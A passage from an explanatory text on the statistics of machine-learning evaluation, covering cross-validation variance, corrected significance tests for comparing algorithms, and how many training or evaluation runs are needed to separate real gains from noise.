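The theorem is about the total variance, including the archive's effect on the trained models, whereas Eve and colleagues subtract that effect. A reduction that looks large as a sample gain can therefore be a small share of the total. The theory also holds an algorithm's random choices fixed or averages over them, but in practice each new training run also draws a new seed.

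It therefore makes sense to start with K-fold and repeat it if the dataset is small and the algorithm is unstable. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under some further conditions, it is better to use a fixed number of training runs for more folds than for repetitions, so one 20-fold run is better than four five-fold runs. By the same argument, leave-one-out usually has the lowest variance of all K-fold schemes, despite its reputation for high variance. This doesn't apply to AUC, because ordinary K-fold only compares positive and negative examples within the same fold, so it compares fewer pairs as the number of folds grows. In their simulations, five-fold AUC had a lower variance than ten-fold AUC at every sample size.

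### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Five-fold cross-validation on the archive produces 1,000 losses, one per image. These losses aren't independent, so dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{1000}$, as one would for an ordinary test set, may not give the right standard error. Images in the same fold are tested on the same trained model, models from different folds share most of their training data, and each image helps train the models tested on the other folds.

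Let $a_1$ be the variance of one loss, $a_2$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[a_1+\Big(\frac nK-1\Big)a_2+\Big(n-\frac nK\Big)a_3\Big].$$

The usual standard error keeps only $a_1$ and ignores the covariances between losses. Each covariance may be tiny, but there are so many pairs that their sum can be large. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features each, of which four mattered, and ran ten-fold cross-validation with a penalised logistic regression. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, which an average correlation of less than 2% between losses is enough to cause. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider to have the right coverage.

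Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that the losses from a single run of K-fold cannot give an estimate of the variance that is unbiased for every population. For estimates built from products of two losses, this follows from the expected values of those products. If $\mu$ is the true average loss, the expected product of two different losses is $a_2+\mu^2$ or $a_3+\mu^2$, and the expected square of one loss is $a_1+\mu^2$. Combining these with the weights in the formula gives the variance plus $\mu^2$. Removing $\mu^2$ would take two independent losses, which a single run doesn't have.

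Repeating the cross-validation doesn't solve the problem either. Ten repetitions on the X-rays might all give accuracies between 89.8% and 90.2%, even though the real standard error could easily be a percentage point. Every repetition uses the same archive, so the spread reflects only the split noise, which O'Connell and Speiser show can be negligible next to the sampling variance.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the intervals on real data, using the 2,047 public datasets from his leakage experiments. Between 1,774 and 1,850 of them could be used for each of three algorithms. He set aside half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and computed a 95% interval for the AUC from the five scores, dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt5$. The interval contained the AUC on the half set aside only 55% of the time. Replacing the factor 1.96 with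 the larger one from the t-distribution, which allows for having only five scores, raised this to 70%. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt5$ raised it to about 87%.

The 55% probably exaggerates the problem, because the AUC on the other half is itself only an estimate. If that estimate is as noisy as the cross-validation score, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time, which is still well above 55%.

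As O'Connell and Speiser explain, Bayle and colleagues (2020) proved that the usual interval is valid in large samples for the average true error of the $K$ models actually trained, if the algorithm is stable. It can also be valid for the algorithm's average error when the test uses the same smooth loss that training minimised, but it tends to fail when the two losses differ. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, which scored predicted probabilities by squared error, the terms the usual formula leaves out made up 45% of the first-order variance.

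### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues get around the impossibility result by running cross-validation inside cross-validation, so that they can watch how far its estimates miss. Their procedure shares its name with a common method for tuning, but its purpose is to estimate the standard error. With ten folds, it works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine. This gives an estimated error.
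2. Train a model on all nine folds and test it on the fold that was set aside. This gives a second, independent measurement of that model's error.
3. Square the difference between the two. Part of this comes from the inaccuracy of the cross-validation and part from the small size of the outer fold.
4. Estimate the second part with the ordinary formula for a test set, which is valid here because the model never saw the outer fold.
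5. Do this for every fold and for many reshuffles, average both quantities, and subtract the second from the first.

For the 1,000 X-rays, each outer fold has 100 images, so at 90% accuracy the second part is 9 squared percentage points. Suppose the average squared difference is 10.6. Subtracting the second part leaves 1.6. Bates and colleagues multiply this by 9/10, because the inner cross-validation used only nine tenths of the data, which gives 1.44 and a standard error of 1.2 points. The usual formula would give 0.95 points. Many reshuffles are necessary because the result depends on a small difference between two larger, noisy numbers.

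In a fuller version of the simulation with 90 examples, the usual intervals failed to contain the final model's error 28% of the time and the nested ones 13%, against a target of 10%. The nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones. Intervals from a single held-out fifth of the data were more than twice as wide as the usual ones and still missed the error 16% of the time, partly because the final model had been retrained on all the data.

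The drawback is the computing time. Each of the ten outer folds takes nine training runs for the inner cross-validation and one for the outer test, so a single pass takes 100 runs instead of ten, and Bates and colleagues used 200 random splits. This is practical for a regression that trains in a fraction of a second, but if a network takes a day to train, one pass takes more than three months on one machine.

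## When do repeated splits show that one algorithm beats another?

Suppose a developer compares two learning algorithms, A and B, on ten random 90/10 splits of an archive with one X-ray per patient. B's accuracy is 1.0 percentage point higher on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. An ordinary t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{1.0}{1.2/\sqrt{10}}\approx 2.6.$$

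With ten differences, any $t$ above 2.26 is significant at the 5% level. B's advantage is significant by this test (p = 0.03), but the t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent, and these all come from the same patients.

The test must also compare the algorithms themselves, which is harder than comparing two trained models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of an email program that learns to filter junk from each user's own messages. Its developers must choose an algorithm before any user's filter has been trained, so comparing two trained filters is not enough.

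### Why more splits produce more false positives

As with repeated cross-validation, the spread between splits reflects only split noise. The standard error of 0.38 points therefore leaves out how much the average over all possible splits would change with other patients. With 1,000 splits, the computed standard error would fall to 0.04 points, and even a tiny advantage that B happens to have on these patients would become statistically significant.

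Dietterich showed this in a simulation with two imaginary algorithms, A and B, that had the same overall error rate. A made more mistakes on one half of the population, and B made more on the other. If each algorithm has an error rate of 5% on its better half and 15% on the other, a dataset of 300 examples with 160 from A's better half gives A an expected error of 9.7% and B one of 10.3%. Splitting this dataset repeatedly confirms A's lead, although the two algorithms are equally accurate on the population as a whole.

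A false positive is a significant difference between two algorithms that are equally good on average. Dietterich also measured how often this happens with real algorithms. He used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, and nearest neighbour, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. On each of three problems he handicapped the better of the two until their average accuracies matched. The table combines the simulations and the real experiments:

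| Test | Training runs per algorithm | False positives (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on one split | 1 | Never above 5% |
| t-test over random splits | Usually 30 | Far above 5%, rising with the number of splits |
| t-test over ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | Up to about 10% |
| 5×2 test | 10 | Acceptable, with occasional failures |

The t-test over random splits was the most popular test in machine learning at the time. It did so badly in the simulation that Dietterich left it out of the real experiments and advised against ever using it. The t-test over ten-fold cross-validation uses test sets that don't overlap, but any two of its training sets share most of their examples.

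### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's own proposal avoids overlapping training sets within each repetition. The developer splits the data into two random halves, trains both algorithms on each half, tests them on the other half, and does this five times. Let $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ be the two accuracy differences from repetition $i$. Their estimated variance is $s_i^2=(d_{i1}-d_{i2})^2/2$, and the test statistic is

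$$t=\frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2+s_5^2)/5}}.$$

Its distribution is approximately a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, so $t$ has to exceed 2.57.

The numerator is just one of the ten differences. Dietterich had found that the average over the folds was occasionally far off because the folds are correlated, and that this made ordinary t-values too large. Five repetitions is a compromise, since fewer would make the variance estimate too noisy and more would make the dependence between repetitions a problem. The derivation needs several independence assumptions that Dietterich knew to be false, so he justified the test mainly by its results on two algorithms and three datasets.

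Because the numerator of $t$ is a single difference, the result can depend on the order of the two halves. Suppose the five pairs of differences are (2.4, 1.0), (1.2, 2.0), (2.0, 0.8), (1.6, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.0) points. The denominator is 0.74, so $t$ is 3.2 and the test favors B. If the halves of the first split had come in the opposite order, the numerator would have been 1.0 and $t$ only 1.3, too low to favor B. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the outcome can depend on factors that should not matter and proposed using all ten differences. His statistic is the sum of their squares divided by twice the sum of the five variances. In this example it is 27.3/5.5 ≈ 4.9, just above the 5% threshold of 4.7. In his simulations, the combined test had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

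The 5×2 test also trains on only half the data, and it misses many real differences. On a letter-recognition task where the algorithms differed by about 10 percentage points, Dietterich's recommended tests detected the difference only about a third of the time.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, keep the ordinary splits and repair the standard error instead. Let each of the $J$ differences have variance $v$, and let any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The correction follows in three steps:

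1. The average of the differences has variance $v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$, which is the formula for repeated splits from the previous section.
2. The observed variance $S^2$ of the differences is $v(1-\rho)$ on average. Whatever the splits have in common moves all the differences together, so it doesn't show up in their spread.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives $\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. This is the number by which $S^2$ has to be multiplied, whereas the ordinary t-test uses only $\frac1J$.

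The correlation $\rho$ is hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio use their approximation from the previous section, the test share. With $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ then becomes $n_2/n_1$, and the corrected statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{S\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}}}.$$

For the ten 90/10 splits, this gives

$$t=\frac{1.0}{1.2\sqrt{\frac1{10}+\frac19}}=\frac{1.0}{0.55}\approx1.8.$$

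The threshold is still 2.26, so B's lead is no longer significant. The p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10, and the 95% interval for the difference now runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points.

The same formula shows how quickly the ordinary test goes wrong. The last column assumes that the differences are normally distributed and that their correlation is exactly the test share:

| 90/10 splits | Ordinary standard error | Corrected standard error | False positives of the ordinary test |
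|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 points | 0.55 points | 15% |
| 30 | 0.22 points | 0.46 points | 33% |
| 100 | 0.12 points | 0.42 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points | 0.40 points | 85% |

Extra splits help a little. If 100 splits gave the same average and standard deviation, the corrected $t$ would be 2.4, which is significant, while the ordinary $t$ would be 8.3.

Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on 500 samples of 300 letter images, comparing a decision tree with a handicapped nearest-neighbour rule. At a target false-positive rate of 10%, the ordinary t-test over repeated splits had a "ridiculously high" rate, while the corrected test and the 5×2 test stayed close to the target. Even with 40% of its data discarded, the corrected test had more power than the 5×2 test. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

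The correction can be too small or too large. If the true correlation is higher than the test share, for example because an unusual archive affects all the trained models in the same way, the correction is too small and the test still gives too many false positives. In Nadeau and Bengio's more cautious alternative, the developer divides the archive into two halves and runs the whole repeated comparison on each. The halves share no patients, so half the squared gap between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for an archive of half the size. The variance for the full archive is probably smaller, so this estimate tends to be too high. It is also noisy, so the developer has to repeat the halving five to ten times.

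### Would fresh splits give the same verdict?

Two researchers who run the same algorithms and the same test on the same archive can still reach different conclusions because their random splits differ. In the X-ray example, drawing a new set of ten splits typically changes the average difference by 0.38 points, so one researcher might easily get 0.6 points and the other 1.4. With the same standard deviation as before, the corrected $t$ is 1.1 for the first researcher and 2.5 for the second, and only the second would report that B is better.

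*The Effect of Instance-Space Partition on Significance* used uncorrected tests to compare two decision-tree algorithms and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic algorithm. In some cases, one algorithm was significantly better with one division into folds, and its rival was significantly better with another division of the same data. The paper recommends averaging the t-values from several divisions. This makes the result more stable, but each t-value is still calculated as if the folds were independent.

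Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argue that researchers should judge a test by its replicability, meaning how often it gives the same verdict when someone splits the same data afresh, as well as by its errors. They recommend ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation with Nadeau and Bengio's correction. Using a hundred splits instead of ten reveals little more about other patients, but it reduces the chance that the verdict depends on the shuffle. In the X-ray example, the typical change in the result between fresh sets of splits falls from 0.38 points with ten splits to about 0.12 with a hundred.

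### Comparing nearly identical algorithms

Some of the difficulty disappears if the claim is only about the models trained during cross-validation. The usual confidence interval is then valid in large samples if the algorithm is stable. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) also applies this result to the difference between two algorithms, but the difference itself must then be stable, and it may not be even when each algorithm is stable on its own.

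*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) measures this with two quantities. Let $h$ be the difference between the two models' losses on a new example, after both have trained on the same $n$ examples.

- *Loss stability*, $\gamma$, measures the effect of replacing one training example. It is the expected squared change in $h$ on a new example, after subtracting the change in the average of $h$ over all new examples.
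- *Variance between examples*, $\sigma^2$, measures how much $h$ differs from one new example to another, after averaging over training sets.

The comparison is relatively stable if

$$r=\frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

goes to zero as $n$ grows. For a single algorithm, $h$ is just its loss, and $\sigma^2$ normally settles at a positive value because some examples are harder than others. When two algorithms are nearly identical, their losses almost cancel and $\sigma^2$ itself goes to zero, so $\gamma$ has to shrink even faster.

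Their main example is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They compare a Lasso with penalty $\sqrt n$ to one with penalty $\sqrt n+1$, on data that suit the method perfectly, with a linear relationship, independent normal inputs and normal noise. The instability is easiest to explain with soft-thresholding, a closely related method. It moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by the penalty divided by $n$, and sets to zero any that would cross it.

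1. If an input has a real effect, the larger penalty moves its coefficient by an extra $1/n$. The two models' losses then differ by something of order $1/n$, so $\sigma^2$ is of order $1/n^2$.
2. If an input has no effect, its ordinary coefficient is pure noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, about as large as the threshold. Replacing one training example moves it by about $1/n$, which pushes it across the threshold with a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$.
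3. A crossing switches the extra $1/n$ on or off, which changes $h$ by a squared amount of order $1/n^2$. Multiplying this by the probability gives a $\gamma$ of order $1/(n^2\sqrt n)$.

So $r$ grows like $\sqrt n$, and collecting more data makes the problem worse. For soft-thresholding alone, $r$ shrinks like $1/n$.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey simulated the comparison with ten inputs, four of which had an effect, and between 100 and 100,000 examples. At the largest size, intervals for a single Lasso contained the true error about as often as they should, but intervals for the difference missed the true difference far too often. Choosing the penalty by an inner cross-validation led to the same problem. They prove the relative instability, but the evidence for bad intervals comes from the simulations, and whether instability always makes an interval unreliable is an open question.

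Many comparisons are unaffected. In the simulations, ridge regressions with slightly different penalties were relatively stable, and so was soft-thresholding when every input had an effect. No simple check exists yet for more complicated algorithms. The true difference in the Lasso example is also tiny, since with 100,000 examples the extra penalty changes a coefficient by about 0.00001, so the practical danger is mistaking a trivial change in tuning for a proven improvement.

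If each algorithm is stable on its own, the developer can get a safer interval for the difference between their errors. For 95% confidence, the developer computes a 97.5% interval for each algorithm's error and subtracts the opposite ends. If these intervals are 8.9 to 11.1% for A and 7.9 to 10.1% for B, the interval for A's error minus B's is −1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Such an interval can be very wide because it ignores that both algorithms were run on the same examples.

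### What no test can do without assumptions

Luo and Barber prove that a test comparing two algorithms' average errors without any assumptions about the algorithms is almost useless unless there is far more data than the algorithms train on. Their theorem covers every black-box test, meaning one that can run the algorithms on any datasets, including artificial ones, but can't inspect their code.

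Suppose $N$ examples are available and the question is which algorithm is better when trained on $n$. Let $\Delta$ be B's true average advantage and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest advantage any model could have over another. The loss difference on one example lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the inputs or labels can take infinitely many values. If the test's false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of algorithms and every population, then

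$$P(\text{the test finds B better})\le\alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta+c}{\Delta_{\max}-c}\right)^{N/n},\qquad c=\frac{M(1/\alpha-1)}{N},$$

as long as $c$ is smaller than $\Delta_{\max}$.

In the X-ray example, suppose that $N=1{,}000$, $n=900$, the target false-positive rate is 5%, and B's true advantage is one percentage point. With right-or-wrong losses, $M$ is 1, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is also 1 if one model could always be right and another always wrong. The chance of detecting B's advantage is then at most 5.2%, barely better than declaring a winner at random 5% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 250,000 patients, roughly 280 times the training size.

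The limit exists because an algorithm can have a rare weakness that doesn't show up in the data. For example, one X-ray in 90,000 might have a peculiarity that ruins B's training, so that B's model is always wrong while A's is always right. About 1% of training sets with 900 images contain such an X-ray, which is enough to cancel B's one-point advantage. But an archive of 1,000 images has about a 99% chance of containing none, and then B looks exactly like an algorithm without this flaw. A test that rarely favors the flawed B must therefore also rarely favor the sound one. XLM-RoBERTa's occasional training failures, which pulled its average below BERT's in the previous section, are a milder real case.

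Luo and Barber show that more elaborate resampling can't get around this. For right-or-wrong losses, a simple test of one algorithm's error already has close to the best possible power. The test splits the data into separate batches, trains one model on each, and tests each model on a single example. Assuming the algorithm is stable doesn't help either, unless it is so stable that all its trained models have practically the same error.

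The corrected t-test can still be useful despite the theorem, which assumes that a test must protect against every conceivable algorithm, including ones built to fail on one image in 90,000. Most researchers are willing to rule those algorithms out, but the corrected test then depends on assumptions that they can't confirm from the archive.

### What a researcher can still claim

The easiest claim to defend is that one particular trained model is more accurate than another. McNemar's test on an untouched set of independent examples can support this claim without any assumptions about the algorithms.

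After ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher can claim that algorithm B's ten models have a lower average error than algorithm A's. Cross-validation uses every example for testing, and the intervals from 2020 are appropriate if the comparison is relatively stable. In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, these intervals were narrower than the most popular alternatives, and the corresponding tests had more power. The result does not guarantee that B will have a lower error than A when trained on another archive.

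The corrected t-test gives approximate evidence for a claim about the algorithms themselves, and the reported result should include the correction and the number of splits. Someone with a very large dataset can do better by training on several separate subsets. Dietterich credits this approach to DELVE, a University of Toronto project that tested every resulting model on one common test set. If each training subset also has its own test set, the differences are independent. The ordinary t-test and its result of 2.6 would have been appropriate if the ten differences at the start of this section had come from ten separate archives, assuming normality. The drawback is that each model trains on only a fraction of the data, and which algorithm is better may change between 900 and 9,000 X-rays.

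## How many runs are needed to average out noise?

The number of runs needed depends on how large the gap between two methods is relative to the spread between runs of the same method. About 16 runs of each method are usually enough to detect a gap equal to the standard deviation between runs, and about 63 are usually enough for a gap half that size. These numbers account only for randomness that changes from run to run. The test items (the images, questions or tasks in the test set) stay the same, so rerunning can't show how the result would change with other items.

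### What changes between runs

The same code can give different results on the same data for several reasons:

- *Initial weights and data order.* A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order. Many training procedures also distort images at random or switch off random parts of the network. The seed fixes these choices.
- *Hardware arithmetic.* Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the order can vary, so even two runs with the same seed may differ.
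- *Tuning.* The search for good settings makes random choices of its own, and which settings win is partly luck.
- *Sampled answers.* A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token.
- *Environments.* An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. Its tools may respond differently each time, for example because a program runs more slowly.

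### From the spread between runs to a number of runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this spread for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests that check each fix. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

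Half of the combinations used temperature 0, which should in theory give the same result every time. In one of them, Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The average standard deviation was slightly higher at temperature 0 (1.5 points) than at the usual temperatures (1.2 points). A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second run solved the problem.

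The number of runs needed to compare two agents follows from the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and the true gap $\Delta$ between the agents:

1. With $n$ runs of each agent, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.
2. At the 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. In 20% of experiments, the observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. For an 80% chance of detection, $\Delta$ therefore has to be at least $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors.
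4. Solving $\Delta\ge 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, a 2-point gain requires $15.7\times0.5625\approx8.8$, so 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain requires 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for the smallest, median and largest spread they found:

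| True gain | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest numbers of runs are enough only if $\sigma$ is already known from other experiments. If you estimate it from two runs of each agent, a difference must be 4.3 estimated standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96.

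The agents in this experiment solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. The spread across runs is smaller for an agent that solves nearly all of them. At 95%, it is at most 1.0 points if the attempts are independent. But the scores of agents that good may also be closer together.

### Which repetition reduces which noise

Even 36 runs of each agent would only show which is better on these 500 tasks. To see what each kind of repetition achieves, let $y_{smr}$ be the result on test item $m$ of the model trained with seed $s$, in its $r$-th evaluation. It has five parts:

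$$y_{smr}=\mu+a_s+b_m+(ab)_{sm}+e_{smr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each of the other parts varies around zero with its own variance:

| Part | Meaning | What reduces its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, $a_s$ | Some training runs produce better models than others | More training runs |
| Item, $b_m$ | Some items are harder for every model | More test items |
| Interaction, $(ab)_{sm}$ | One model finds an item easy that another finds hard | More training runs or more items |
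| Residual noise, $e_{smr}$ | The same model gives different results on the same item | More training runs, items or evaluations |

With $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ items and $n_r$ evaluations of each model on each item, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

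*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) estimated all four variances for a small game called XLand-MiniGrid. The player must find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps on a seven-by-seven grid, but sees only the squares in front of it. The experiment trained an LSTM, a neural network that can carry information from one step to the next, and an MLP, a neural network with no memory, using 30 seeds for each. It tested them on the same 64 maps, then replayed every test three times without retraining.

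From the four variances for the MLP, one can calculate what a tenfold increase in each kind of repetition would achieve. The entries are in squared percentage points, except for the standard error:

| Design | Seed | Item | Interaction | Noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 64 maps, 1 evaluation | 32.0 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 8.3 points |
| 10 seeds | 3.2 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 points |
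| 10 evaluations | 32.0 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 7.2 points |
| 640 maps | 32.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 points |

More seeds help most here, but they never reduce the item part. With 64 maps, the item part alone gives a standard error of 3.8 points for a claim about new maps, so the 95% interval extends at least 7.4 points on either side of the estimate, however many networks one trains. If the claim is only about which network does better on these 64 maps, the item part cancels because both networks play the same maps.

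The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of games and the MLP in 58.9%. At this level of noise, three seeds per network are enough to detect a true gap of 20 points, but a gap of 10 takes 11 seeds and a gap of 5 takes 43. Replaying each test three times lowers the 43 only to 36, because most of the variation comes from real differences between the trained networks. Reveron-Fonseca paired the runs by seed, but this made little difference, evidently because a seed that helps one architecture doesn't tend to help the other. The two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points between seeds. If their results were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, which is about what was observed.

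The number of runs needed also depends on what one measures. A common yes/no measure in this field is whether a network has learned the task, defined here as two successive checks above a threshold of at least 75%. Replaying the checks reversed the result for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful seeds would take 93 seeds, or 46 if one replays every check three times. With the success rate averaged over the whole of training, nine seeds can detect a 5-point gap, but the LSTM's lead is only 5.8 points because both networks start out badly. Detecting that lead takes six or seven seeds, compared with two for the 25-point lead at the end of training.

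Averaging over more runs makes the estimate of a gap more precise, but it doesn't explain the gap. In further experiments, an MLP that received the current step number as an extra input came within about 5 points of the LSTM, so most of what looked like an advantage from memory came from the LSTM's ability to keep track of time.

### Which sources matter most in training

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation on five tasks, which included classifying images and texts and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source at a time, usually across 200 training runs. The choice of training and test data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Data order caused about as much as initial weights, as did tuning on average.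 At the time, most deep-learning papers that reported repeated runs varied only the initial weights, so they averaged out just one of the smaller sources.

A complete repetition would draw new data, new initial weights and a new training order, and would tune the algorithm again from scratch. A hundred such repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, while tuning once and reusing the settings took 21 hours, 51 times less. But all hundred runs then depend on the same tuning result, so beyond some point more runs no longer make their average more precise, just as with repeated splits of one dataset. How soon this happens depends on what else varies. When only the initial weights changed, a hundred runs with shared settings were at best as precise as two complete repetitions. When everything except the tuning changed, they were as precise as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task.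 Varying more sources requires no extra training, so it is better to change the split and every other random choice along with the seed.

### Too few seeds

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, became the best-known example of this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, a false positive because the groups differed only by chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own, and proposes calculating the number of seeds needed in advance.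 Some papers also averaged only their best runs, which biases the result upwards.

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended that researchers who can do only a few runs report confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs. It is less sensitive to extreme runs than the ordinary mean, but it can hide rare failures like XLM-RoBERTa's in the comparison with BERT.

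The problem also affects evaluations of sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into simpler, more interpretable features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored them with 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. On nine of the other 27, each seed produced a different winner. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen 37.5% of the time, so we would expect about ten such metrics among the 27. Training each variant once and picking the best by one of these nine metrics is in effect choosing at random.

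Some of these metrics also give different scores to the same autoencoder when only the evaluation seed changes. One metric averaged 0.094 over five evaluations, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Chanin calculates that two single scores on this metric would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score, before the difference could be distinguished from noise.

The seed can change whether a method appears to help or harm. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-training method based on majority votes changed a language model's accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds.

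### When the spread itself is uncertain

The sample-size formula requires the standard deviation between runs, which researchers often estimate from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been interpreting. Using the standard deviation of these scores, 4.4 points, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 seeds per recipe for an effect of 3.2 points.

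Those numbers are rough guesses. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation from 2.3 to 28 points, and the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point effect could be from 3 to about 400. The scores may not be normally distributed. Two of the three are nearly equal, which suggests that training usually works and sometimes goes wrong. In that case, the important quantity is how often it goes wrong, and three runs are too few to estimate that well.

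*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) shows how misleading a small pilot can be. The experiment measured how errors persist in the notes an agent writes to itself, and the seed determined the topic and the false statement that went into the notes. After three seeds, the seed seemed to account for 2% of the variance and the choice of language model for 94%. After nine seeds, the estimates were 69% for the seed and 14% for the model.

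### Showing that two methods are equally good

A paper that runs each method two or three times, finds no significant difference and concludes that they perform equally well has usually shown only that it had too few runs. To support a claim of equality, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a procedure from drug testing, where it serves to show that a generic drug works like the original:

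1. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. One test checks whether the true difference is greater than $-\delta$, and another whether it is less than $\delta$, each at the 5% level.
3. The methods count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

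For two methods that really are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n\ge\frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\approx17.1\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing at each end of the margin, 20% in total. The factor of 17.1 is close to the 15.7 for detecting a difference, so proving that two methods differ by less than one point takes about as many runs as detecting a one-point gap.

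Knopov and Shvai apply this to an earlier experiment of Knopov's, which compared two ways of training an image model with two runs each. The average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed. The standard deviation between runs was 0.008, so the standard error of the difference was also 0.008. Even if the standard deviation had been known, the 90% interval would have extended 0.013 to either side, which is more than the margin. The test could pass only if the runs happened to lie unusually close together, which has a probability of about 3%. The formula gives 11 runs of each method for an 80% chance of passing, or 12 after allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is estimated.

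Because that standard deviation came from only four runs, the 95% interval for the required number of runs is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest running a pilot and using an upper confidence limit for the variance in the formula instead of the estimate. They also advise at least five runs of each method, because the formula isn't reliable with fewer.

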